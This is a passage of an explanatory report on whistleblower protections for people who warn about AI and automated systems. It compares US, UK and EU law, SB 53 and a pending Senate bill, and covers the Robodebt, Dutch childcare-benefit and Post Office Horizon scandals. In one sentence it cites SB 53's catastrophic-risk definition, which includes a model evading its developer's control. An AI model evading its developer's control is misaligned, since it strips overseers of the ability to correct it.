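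The act also allows a whistleblower to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). That share can make up for a lost career, but only for the few whose reports lead to a recovery.

State law fills some of the gaps. In almost every state, an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, but many state courts make an exception for dismissals that violate a clear public policy. *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (New Jersey, 1980) shows the limits of that exception. Grace Pierce, a physician, objected to testing a medicine for infants and elderly people because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which she thought might be harmful. The state's supreme court accepted that professional ethics could be a source of public policy, but ruled against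 her because other doctors could reasonably disagree about the risk. A nurse dismissed for objecting to an alert that her hospital's physicians consider sound could lose her case for the same reason.

Some states have gone further by statute. New York protects employees and contractors who report or refuse to take part in a practice that poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry but not contractors, and it protects only reports of a violation of law.

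### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who discloses information if she reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows one of several kinds of failure, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to any individual's health or safety. A warning about a risk to a single patient can therefore qualify, if the worker reasonably believes that giving it is in the public interest.

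The disclosure must contain information, which the Court of Appeal in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) took to mean enough factual detail to show the alleged failure. "This algorithm is unfair" would not be enough, but "the agency refused 60 people whose letters described changing symptoms, and nobody opened the letters" might be. The law protects a worker against dismissal only if the disclosure was the only or main reason for it. For lesser punishments, such as bad shifts, the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer. American federal employees face an easier test for dismissal, because the disclosure only has to be a contributing factor.

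The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, including data protection and product safety. It protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the AI Act. Once a person shows that she reported a breach and suffered a detriment, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds for treating her that way.

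Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The protection began on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, though national law may lag behind in some member states. Before that date, people who contacted the EU's AI Office through its new reporting tool had to rely mainly on confidentiality, although a report that also described a breach of data protection law could already qualify for protection.

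The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, decide within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and normally report back within three months (eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that complaints under Article 85 go through a separate tool and are not anonymous. An employee who uses the wrong tool could reveal her name by accident.

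An Article 87 claim also requires an infringement. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and those for high-risk systems come last. If an employee reports that her agency ignores the human-oversight rules in Article 14 before those rules apply, she may not be reporting an infringement of the Act, though data protection law might still help her.

### Rules for staff of AI developers

Special rules for AI developers grew out of disputes over secrecy. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not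 yet illegal.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was a response to this problem. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet that definition in January 2026. A hospital or welfare agency that only uses AI is unlikely to meet it.

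SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The text reproduced by FindLaw defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as evading its developer's control or giving expert help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes a danger to exactly 50 people, one that might kill hundreds in separate incidents, and a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out.

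Other employees of these companies have some protection too. A developer violates SB 53 if it publishes a misleading statement about its safety measures or hides a critical incident, and any employee can report that under California's general whistleblower law. This protection may be more useful, because an employee can more easily check a published promise against what the company did than estimate how many people might die.

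A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The burden of proof is similar to that for federal employees. The employee must first meet a contributing-factor test, and the employer must then respond with clear and convincing evidence, as the text on FindLaw shows. A court can order a temporary halt to retaliation. It must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

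Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter. An employee may use the channel if she believes her report in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

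Lawyers disagree about the penalty a developer would face for retaliation under California's SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), written for employers, warns of civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. LawAI puts the penalty for retaliation at $10,000 and says the $1 million maximum applies to the law's other rules. LawAI is probably right, because the retaliation rules are in the state's Labor Code, separate from the transparency rules. The employee can also sue for damages.

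A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover many more people. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, so a nurse at a private hospital would qualify, although Legal 500 describes the bill as a law for employees of AI companies. Independent contractors and former staff would also qualify. Those covered could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security flaw that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security.

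Much would depend on how courts read those words. A nurse who first warns her manager about a dangerous alert may not yet be reporting a failure to respond, since nobody has had time to act. The definition of AI is broad but circular because it covers machine learning "or other forms of artificial intelligence". It would probably include nH Predict, but might leave out software that applies fixed rules, such as Robodebt's.

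An employee who won a case under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would get her job back, with double back pay and compensation. Her employer could not make her give up these rights in a contract or force her into arbitration first. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, cites companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill.

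Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with senators from both parties on 15 May 2025. In June 2026, he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September he tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them. His bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500, and Congress had not finished the defence bill at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Grassley's bill will lapse unless it passes before a new Congress meets in January 2027. A draft called the Great American AI Act also contains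 whistleblower protections.

States passed other AI laws that could help employees indirectly. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers from leaving discipline and firing decisions to AI alone. Once it takes effect, California's general whistleblower statute will protect an employee who reports that software alone fired a colleague, because the employee will be reporting a violation of law. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose safety measures and report incidents. The state's attorney general has already opened a confidential portal for AI workers, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

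### A nurse, an analyst and a contractor

These laws differ most in their treatment of contractors, lawful dangers and the press.

| Law | Protects contractors? | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Protects telling a journalist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | No | Yes, if substantial and specific | Usually, unless a statute forbids release or the information is classified |
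| California's general law | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | Catastrophic risks only, for covered employees | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific | No |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (still a bill) | Yes | Yes, if the employer fails to respond appropriately | No |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Many of them | Yes, for anyone's health or safety | Under strict conditions |
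| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Only if the practice defeats the purpose of an EU rule | Under conditions |

Suppose a nurse decides a sepsis alert is wrong, skips the protocol and receives a written warning. Most of these laws do not help her, because she made a clinical decision and reported no wrongdoing. She has a better argument if, like Adam Hart in Nevada, she told a superior that the prescribed fluid could endanger the patient. In Britain, that report could qualify for protection. In New York, she could also argue that she refused to take part in a dangerous practice, but one unsuitable order may not be a substantial danger to the public. California's general whistleblower law would require her to have reasonable cause to believe the order was illegal.

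Even if her warning qualifies for protection, the hospital can reply that it disciplined her for skipping the protocol, not for what she said. She did both within a minute of each other, so a court would find it hard to separate them. She could improve her position by promptly sending a written report that describes the patient's symptoms and explains why the alert misfired. That would give her a dated disclosure, but the law would still protect the report, not the override. Her right to override would have to come from elsewhere, such as a union contract or a law on nursing practice.

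An analyst who reports a systematic error usually has a stronger case, partly because she has more data. Suppose a welfare agency accepts that 10% of its refusals will be wrong. Ms Hughes finds three wrong refusals among 20 of her files, when she should expect two. Chance alone would produce three or more about one time in three, so she has little reason to believe that anything is unusual. The analyst examines 2,000 files and finds 300 wrong refusals, when she should expect 200. The excess of 100 is more than seven times the standard deviation of about 13, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

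Her figures make her belief reasonable, but she still has to connect them to wrongdoing that the law covers. At a US federal agency, she could argue that the software ignores evidence that regulations require the agency to consider, or that managers grossly mismanaged the programme by keeping the software after they saw her results. At a private insurer in California, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the errors broke a law. If the insurer had also misled Medicare about the errors, she might have a claim under the False Claims Act.

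Federal law also sets a harder test for employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing, such as internal auditors. When they disclose something in the normal course of their duties, they have to prove that the agency acted in reprisal. This harder test probably doesn't apply to an analyst who only tests software. Grassley has proposed closing loopholes in the federal act so that agencies cannot fire employees for disclosing violations. Capitol Releases quotes a supporter who describes such employees as "simply doing their jobs".

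Now suppose the analyst is a contractor who maintains the software, and she gives her spreadsheet to a journalist. United States law may not protect her. The Whistleblower Protection Act can cover a federal employee who goes to the press. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. But the act doesn't cover contractors. A separate statute protects the staff of federal contractors when they report to people such as an inspector general or a member of Congress, but not to a journalist. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to take up a bill to expand protection for contractors. Grassley's AI bill would cover contractors, but it wouldn't protect this one for talking to the journalist.

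She would have better prospects in the EU. The directive protects public disclosure if she first reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can also go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities would conceal the evidence. British law has similar conditions and also requires that she not act for personal gain. She would lose protection in Britain if the disclosure were itself a crime, which is a good reason to remove Mr Dolan's name and medical details from the spreadsheet before she shows it to anyone.

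### Why lawful harm and disagreement fall outside

Refusing Mr Dolan could be harmful but lawful. Suppose the legislation requires the agency to score walking distance as a single number and to refuse anyone below 50. The agency then breaks no law by refusing him, and Ms Hughes would have no protection under California's general statute for reporting it. The federal act does not protect communications about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that they show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. Months without income could damage Mr Dolan's health, but she might struggle to present that as a substantial and specific danger to the public.

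Some limit on protection is reasonable. An agency has to choose between imperfect methods, and whichever it chooses, some employee will believe another would have been better. If every such objection were a protected disclosure, the agency would need clear and convincing evidence to discipline anyone who had once criticised its software and could link the discipline to that criticism. Protecting only disclosures about serious matters reserves this heavy burden for cases that justify it.

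LawAI suggests that SB 53 protects only covered employees because people responsible for dealing with safety incidents are best placed to judge the risks and will make better-informed reports. That is plausible, but the restriction leaves out an engineer on another team who comes across a problem by accident. The rationale also doesn't explain why contractors should have no protection, since developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier draft of the bill covered contractors. The bill's sponsor later said he could not recall key details of the late changes, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

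Employers' reasons for restricting disclosure mostly concern control of information. A hospital must keep patients' records private, and a developer doesn't want competitors to learn about its unreleased model from the press. Internal reporting also lets an employer fix a fault before it harms more people. Mondaq warns companies that employees' concerns may reach New York's attorney general "whether well-founded or not", and a false accusation can ruin an innocent manager's reputation. These are stronger arguments against unrestricted disclosure to the press than against confidential reports to a regulator, which can check allegations before anyone publishes them.

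Townhall claims that more than 90% of whistleblowers who suffer reputational harm had not followed established procedures, but gives no source for the figure. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show that following procedures would have protected them, because whistleblowers who kept their reputations may have failed to follow procedures just as often.

Employers may also fear that wider protection would bring many trivial complaints. For decades, federal employees have been able to report substantial and specific dangers, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have applied this standard without requiring a catastrophe. Craddock's case suggests that judges can also use it to dismiss minor complaints. But the case took three years to resolve, and a private employer would have to pay its own lawyers for that long even if it won.

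## Who warned and who was punished in three public scandals

The disputes at Veterans Affairs and the Mayo Clinic are unresolved, so it is not yet clear why those employees lost their jobs. The evidence is firmer for three older scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Official inquiries and courts there have read the internal documents, questioned managers who received warnings, and established that the main warnings were right. Readers can also use their findings to compare what happened to the people who objected with what happened to the people in charge.

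### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, the first part of a report on officials' conduct.

If a person's averaged pay for a fortnight was higher than the income she had declared, the department asked her to prove her declaration was correct. It demanded repayment if she did not, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out.

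Ms Park is an invented claimant of a simplified benefit that pays $500 a fortnight to someone with no income. A claimant can earn $100 before her benefit is reduced, then loses 50 cents of it for each further dollar. Ms Park works for the first half of the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and declares zero income each time. The department correctly pays her 13 × $500, or $6,500.

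Her annual pay is 13 × $2,000, or $26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is $1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. An income of $1,000 would reduce her benefit by ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5, or $450. The department therefore concludes that it overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850. A 10% penalty, which the scheme could add automatically, brings the demand to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

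Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't have steady, full-time work. The Royal Commission's expert on averaging explained in The Conversation that students are especially likely to get a false result because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake when its fraud software spread people's earnings across weeks they had not worked.

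According to extracts from the Royal Commission's report, collected in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department's compliance officers used to examine each file and could ask employers for records. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the claimant agreed that the result matched what she had earned. Robodebt averaged income automatically whenever a claimant failed to supply an acceptable alternative, which could require payslips from five years earlier. A pilot suggested that 60% of the planned cases would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

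### Warnings from two departments

Officials objected before the scheme began. In November 2014, David Mason of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, wrote that averaging was "flawed" because the law assessed income fortnight by fortnight. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists further objections from January 2015. Murray Kimber, a branch manager in the same department, said the plan would need new legislation. Another manager, Andrew Whitecross, told Human Services that his department did not support it. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, emailed her concerns.

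A Cabinet committee approved the proposal it received in March 2015. The proposal did not mention averaging or the legal objection to it, and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

Colleen Taylor saw the results as a compliance officer in Queensland. In early 2016, she began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk. She said that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed and that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act." In February 2017, she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services. Taylor was worried that others were misleading Campbell, so she explained how much the department had changed the way it calculated debts.

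The Canberra Times reported that she retired that July, after her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people had gone unheeded. She had objected through the channels open to her, and the public accounts of her case mention no disciplinary action.

Another long-serving employee went to a journalist in January 2017. Within 15 minutes of hearing about it, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, had dictated a reply that did not address the false debts. According to a summary of the employee's allegations, the system had specific faults, such as counting the same income twice, and officers could not check the automated result against evidence the person had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect but introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission considered a tacit admission that some of the staff's concerns were valid. Macdonald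 notes that other public servants told the commission they had felt silenced, and that some left.

### Who kept Robodebt running

The Royal Commission found that senior managers measured success by the number of completed reviews and the money saved. In their 2016 briefings to the minister, they left out staff concerns and problems with the system. The commission also found that Tudge knew the scheme was sending inaccurate debt notices, and that Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, did not advise executives about the legal risk because she knew they did not want to hear it.

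The best chance to stop the scheme came in early 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. Social Services held legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In a chapter sealed until March 2026, the Royal Commission found that Wilson failed to mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017. Her department later handed it over, but claimed that Human Services had since changed its plans to address the concerns. The commission found that the claim was false and that Wilson knew it. She had questioned averaging herself two years earlier.

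In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with legislation, and it continued for another two and a half years. The government gave up debts based solely on averages only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt.

### Breaches, settlements and two corruption findings

In September 2024, a public-service investigation found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. It named only Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, according to SBS. The New Daily (2024) reported that Campbell's 12 breaches included failing to seek legal advice and failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblower complaints. Taylor's employer had therefore breached its duties to people like her, at least through its most senior official.

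Campbell and Leon committed 25 breaches between them, but neither received a penalty because both had left the public service (PS News). The Defence Department had suspended Campbell without pay from a later senior post in July 2023, and she resigned within weeks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended changing the law so that the public service could make disciplinary declarations against former officials. A declaration would put the breach on record, but an official could still avoid demotion or dismissal by leaving first.

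The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided not to investigate them, but it reconsidered after its inspector criticised how the commissioner had handled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A deputy commissioner took over. On 11 March 2026, the anti-corruption commission published findings that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

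The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Campbell, Musolino, the Social Services official Catherine Halbert, and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Halbert knowingly engaged in conduct that misled the Ombudsman or was meant to, but a finding of corrupt conduct requires more than that. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), the anti-corruption commission blamed failings by the departments for Morrison not realising that their advice was misleading. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the outcome supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. Officials had averaged income for years, but not automatically and on this scale.

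Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on the basis of this investigation. The commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors also could not use key admissions the investigators had obtained. When an inquiry can compel answers, the public learns more, but prosecutors generally can't use those answers to convict the person who gave them.

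Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, had $11,500 taken from her bank account without warning under the scheme. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

The government paid compensation from public funds. When it settled a class action in November 2020, it had already agreed to return about $746 million that it had collected from 381,000 people. The settlement added $112 million in compensation, an average of about $280 each for 400,000 people. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* put the total cost at $2.4 billion. About $1 billion of that is probably debt that the government cancelled before collecting it, not money paid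 to victims.

The Royal Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and better ways for frontline staff to give feedback. By November 2026, the government had not said when it would publish a draft of the framework, although an independent member of parliament had introduced her own bill, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

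### The Dutch fraud controls

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards registered childcare. It pays in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. For years, officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the cost could lose the whole year's benefit.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 90%, and the parent can't prove she paid €100 of her €1,000 share. If officials based the benefit on the costs she could prove, she would repay €90. Under the all-or-nothing reading of the law, she would repay €9,000. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld that reading until October 2019.

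Officials were also under pressure to catch fraud after a Bulgarian gang's abuse of Dutch benefits became a political scandal in 2013. A special team looked for childcare agencies that might be helping parents to cheat. In some investigations, the benefits office stopped payments to an agency's customers as a group before establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong. If officials classed a parent's mistake as deliberate or grossly negligent, the parent could not get an ordinary payment plan, so a small mistake might leave them with a large debt due at once.

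The tax authority also used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the official who checked an application received no explanation of its high score. This would have made it hard to tell whether the score reflected something suspicious in the application or only the applicant's lack of Dutch nationality.

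The model caused only part of the scandal. It helped determine whose application an official would examine, while the all-or-nothing rule set how much a parent had to repay. Group investigations brought in other parents because of the agency they had used, regardless of their scores.

### Sandra Palmen's memo

Sandra Palmen was a senior legal adviser in the benefits office. In March 2017, the Council of State ruled against the office in a case from one of these group investigations, into a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Palmen examined the file and wrote a memo to her managers within days. She concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents.

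Palmen's managers did not follow the advice. She later told a parliamentary committee that they stopped involving her in the matter. This is her account, not a finding of retaliation. The memo did not become public until autumn 2020. If managers had acted on it in 2017, they could have begun to compensate the Eindhoven parents more than two years earlier, though parents caught by other investigations might still have had to wait.

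In August 2017, the National Ombudsman gave the office a second chance by criticising the treatment of 232 families in the same investigation and calling for compensation. The government did not accept the need for compensation until 2019, after pressure from journalists, lawyers and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It assigned responsibility to ministers, officials, parliament itself and the administrative courts. Some of this criticism supports the officials who applied the strict rule, since the highest court had repeatedly told them they were reading the law correctly, but it doesn't excuse managers who received a legal memo about a case they had just lost.

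Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021. Rutte led his party to victory in an election two months later and formed another cabinet.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In April 2022 it imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, over a separate blacklist of people whom officials had linked to possible fraud. About 270,000 people were on the list, many without knowing. The finance minister was legally responsible for the data in both cases, so taxpayers paid the fines.

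The finance ministry reported its own tax authority to prosecutors in 2020 over possible discrimination and extortion by officials. In January 2021, the prosecution service decided not to open a criminal investigation. It found no grounds to suspect individual officials of those crimes, and Dutch law gives the state immunity from prosecution for governmental tasks. The tax authority could still be found to have discriminated unlawfully, because data protection law can hold an organisation responsible for discriminatory processing, whereas prosecutors had to find an individual with the necessary intent.

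Palmen's career recovered in an unusual way. In December 2024, she became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

The Post Office in Britain relies on sub-postmasters, self-employed people who run local branches under contract. In 1999, it began introducing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and supported. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the system displayed a shortfall, and the Post Office usually expected them to make up the difference.

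Bugs in Horizon could create a shortfall when no money was missing. When hundreds of sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, Mr Justice Fraser found that the system had no button for disputing the figure. To begin the next accounting period, they had to pay the shortfall, accept it as a debt or declare that the cash was there. Some made that declaration to keep their branch open while they looked for the mistake, and the Post Office then accused them of false accounting.

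The Post Office was the alleged victim in these cases, but it also investigated them and brought many of the prosecutions itself, without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting over about £36,000. The Post Office dropped a theft charge on condition that she repay the money and not blame Horizon in court. The second condition kept evidence of faults out of public view, which made it harder for later defendants to show that Horizon was unreliable.

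More than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to Rowe in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Others lost their branches without going to court. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales, refused to accept shortfalls that he could not check, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. He later organised the group of sub-postmasters who sued the Post Office.

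### The presumption that the computer was right

The law made Horizon's figures hard to dispute. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that reviews the law. The commission thought the requirement was burdensome and caught few real errors. Courts then presumed, under common law, that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

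In principle, the defendant only has to raise some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. But Fujitsu kept the error logs, and a sub-postmaster could hardly point to a fault without seeing them. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £74,000 and asked for more records. In 2010, a jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote afterwards that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from blaming the system. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others.

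Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire and called its helpline dozens of times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007, a judge ruled that Castleton had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them. He couldn't, and legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

The presumption rests on the idea that computers usually work, which can be true and still mislead a court. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12,000 branches each balance their accounts 12 times a year and that a bug creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. The software is right 99.99% of the time but still creates about 14 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 14 shortfalls that year, half of the shortfalls investigators see are false. A court therefore needs evidence about the disputed account, not just evidence that the system is generally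 reliable.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. The request did not change the law. The ministry wanted to avoid a rule so wide that prosecutors would need an expert to introduce every text message or breathalyser reading. That is a reasonable aim, although someone would have to decide which software is complicated enough to need proof that it works.

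### Richard Roll and Second Sight

Richard Roll worked on a Fujitsu support team for Horizon in Bracknell from 2001 to 2004. In 2015, he told the BBC programme *Panorama* that Fujitsu staff could get into branch accounts remotely and change data without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had been telling sub-postmasters and the public that nobody else could alter their accounts. If Roll was right, the Post Office could no longer assume that the sub-postmaster had made an unexplained entry.

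Roll testified in the sub-postmasters' lawsuit in 2019, more than a decade after he left Fujitsu, so the company could no longer discipline him. Fujitsu witnesses at first disputed parts of his account and then had to correct their own. Mr Justice Fraser accepted Roll's evidence on remote access. In December 2019, the judge ruled that the earlier version of Horizon had not been at all robust and that bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts.

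The Post Office's own investigators had warned it six years before that judgment. Under pressure from members of parliament, it hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, in 2012. The firm's interim report in July 2013 described two defects that had affected 76 branches. It also said that Second Sight had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, and the Post Office often repeated that sentence in its defence.

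Second Sight continued to examine individual cases and asked for the Post Office's prosecution files. Ian Henderson, one of its two directors, told a parliamentary committee in February 2015 that the Post Office was withholding them. The next month, the Post Office gave the firm notice, shortly before it was due to deliver a more critical report. The Post Office said it would take the remaining cases to mediation itself, except those involving criminal convictions. An organisation may legitimately end a consultancy contract once the work is finished, but Second Sight was saying that it still lacked the documents it needed to finish.

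Post Office managers had another reason for doubt by then. In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a lawyer advising the company, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence for the prosecution had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped using the engineer as a witness but did not disclose the warning to the people his evidence had helped convict. Clarke's advice became public only in 2020.

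### No charges over Horizon by November 2026

A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while the company maintained that its data was accurate. He also could not rule out a "real possibility" that the scandal led 13 people to take their own lives (Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025)). The final volume will deal more fully with who was responsible. In July 2026, Williams said it was still some months away.

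Police are investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice, according to The Independent's *Dozens of Post Office and Fujitsu staff investigated for perjury*. At the end of November 2026, they said they were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. In May, they had reported interviewing 13 of 53 people of interest. The number interviewed probably fell because police had narrowed their list of suspects.

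Nobody could have faced trial by then, because police were still preparing files for prosecutors. They hoped to finish in late 2027 or early 2028 if the team grew from 135 investigators to 210. The Home Office had recently given them another £8.5 million. By comparison, Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* noted that the Post Office paid one law firm £86 million between 2000 and 2024. Police are slow partly because they are being careful, since they have eight million documents to deal with and a rushed prosecution could collapse. But a sub-postmaster convicted in 2001 could wait 27 years to learn whether anyone will face charges.

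Parliament acted faster to clear the victims. In May 2024 it passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once, and Scotland soon passed its own. Paula Vennells, who ran the Post Office from 2012 to 2019, lost her CBE, a national honour, in February 2024.

### Objectors and decision-makers compared

In all three cases, people in the organisation chose to treat automated results as grounds for demanding money, and continued after others told them what was wrong. Only the Dutch case involved machine learning, and none involved a modern AI system acting alone.

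The comparison only partly supports the idea that objectors suffer more than the people they criticise. Sub-postmasters fared far worse than anyone who prosecuted them, but they were contractors whose own accounts were in dispute, and the Post Office treated their objections as suspects' excuses. Taylor and Palmen raised concerns about how their agencies treated other people. Their managers ignored them, and Palmen says she was also excluded, but no inquiry found that either was formally punished. Less prominent employees, including the anonymous Australians who left, may have fared worse.

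Among the decision-makers, politicians were the most likely to lose office, and officials were the most likely to receive an adverse finding without a penalty. Because many people had contributed to each failure (the "problem of many hands"), inquiries could more easily show that an organisation had failed than decide which individuals to punish.

| Person or group | Discipline or formal finding | Prosecution | Lost office or work | No sanction |
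|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleen Taylor, objector | None reported | None | Retired in 2017 | Yes |
| Sandra Palmen, objector | None reported, but says managers excluded her | None | No | Yes, formally |
| Alan Bates, objector | Post Office ended his contract | None | Lost his branch in 2003 | No |
| Seema Misra, objector | None separate from the prosecution | Jailed in 2010, cleared in 2021 | Lost her branch | No |
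| Richard Roll, objector | None | None | Had already left Fujitsu | Yes |
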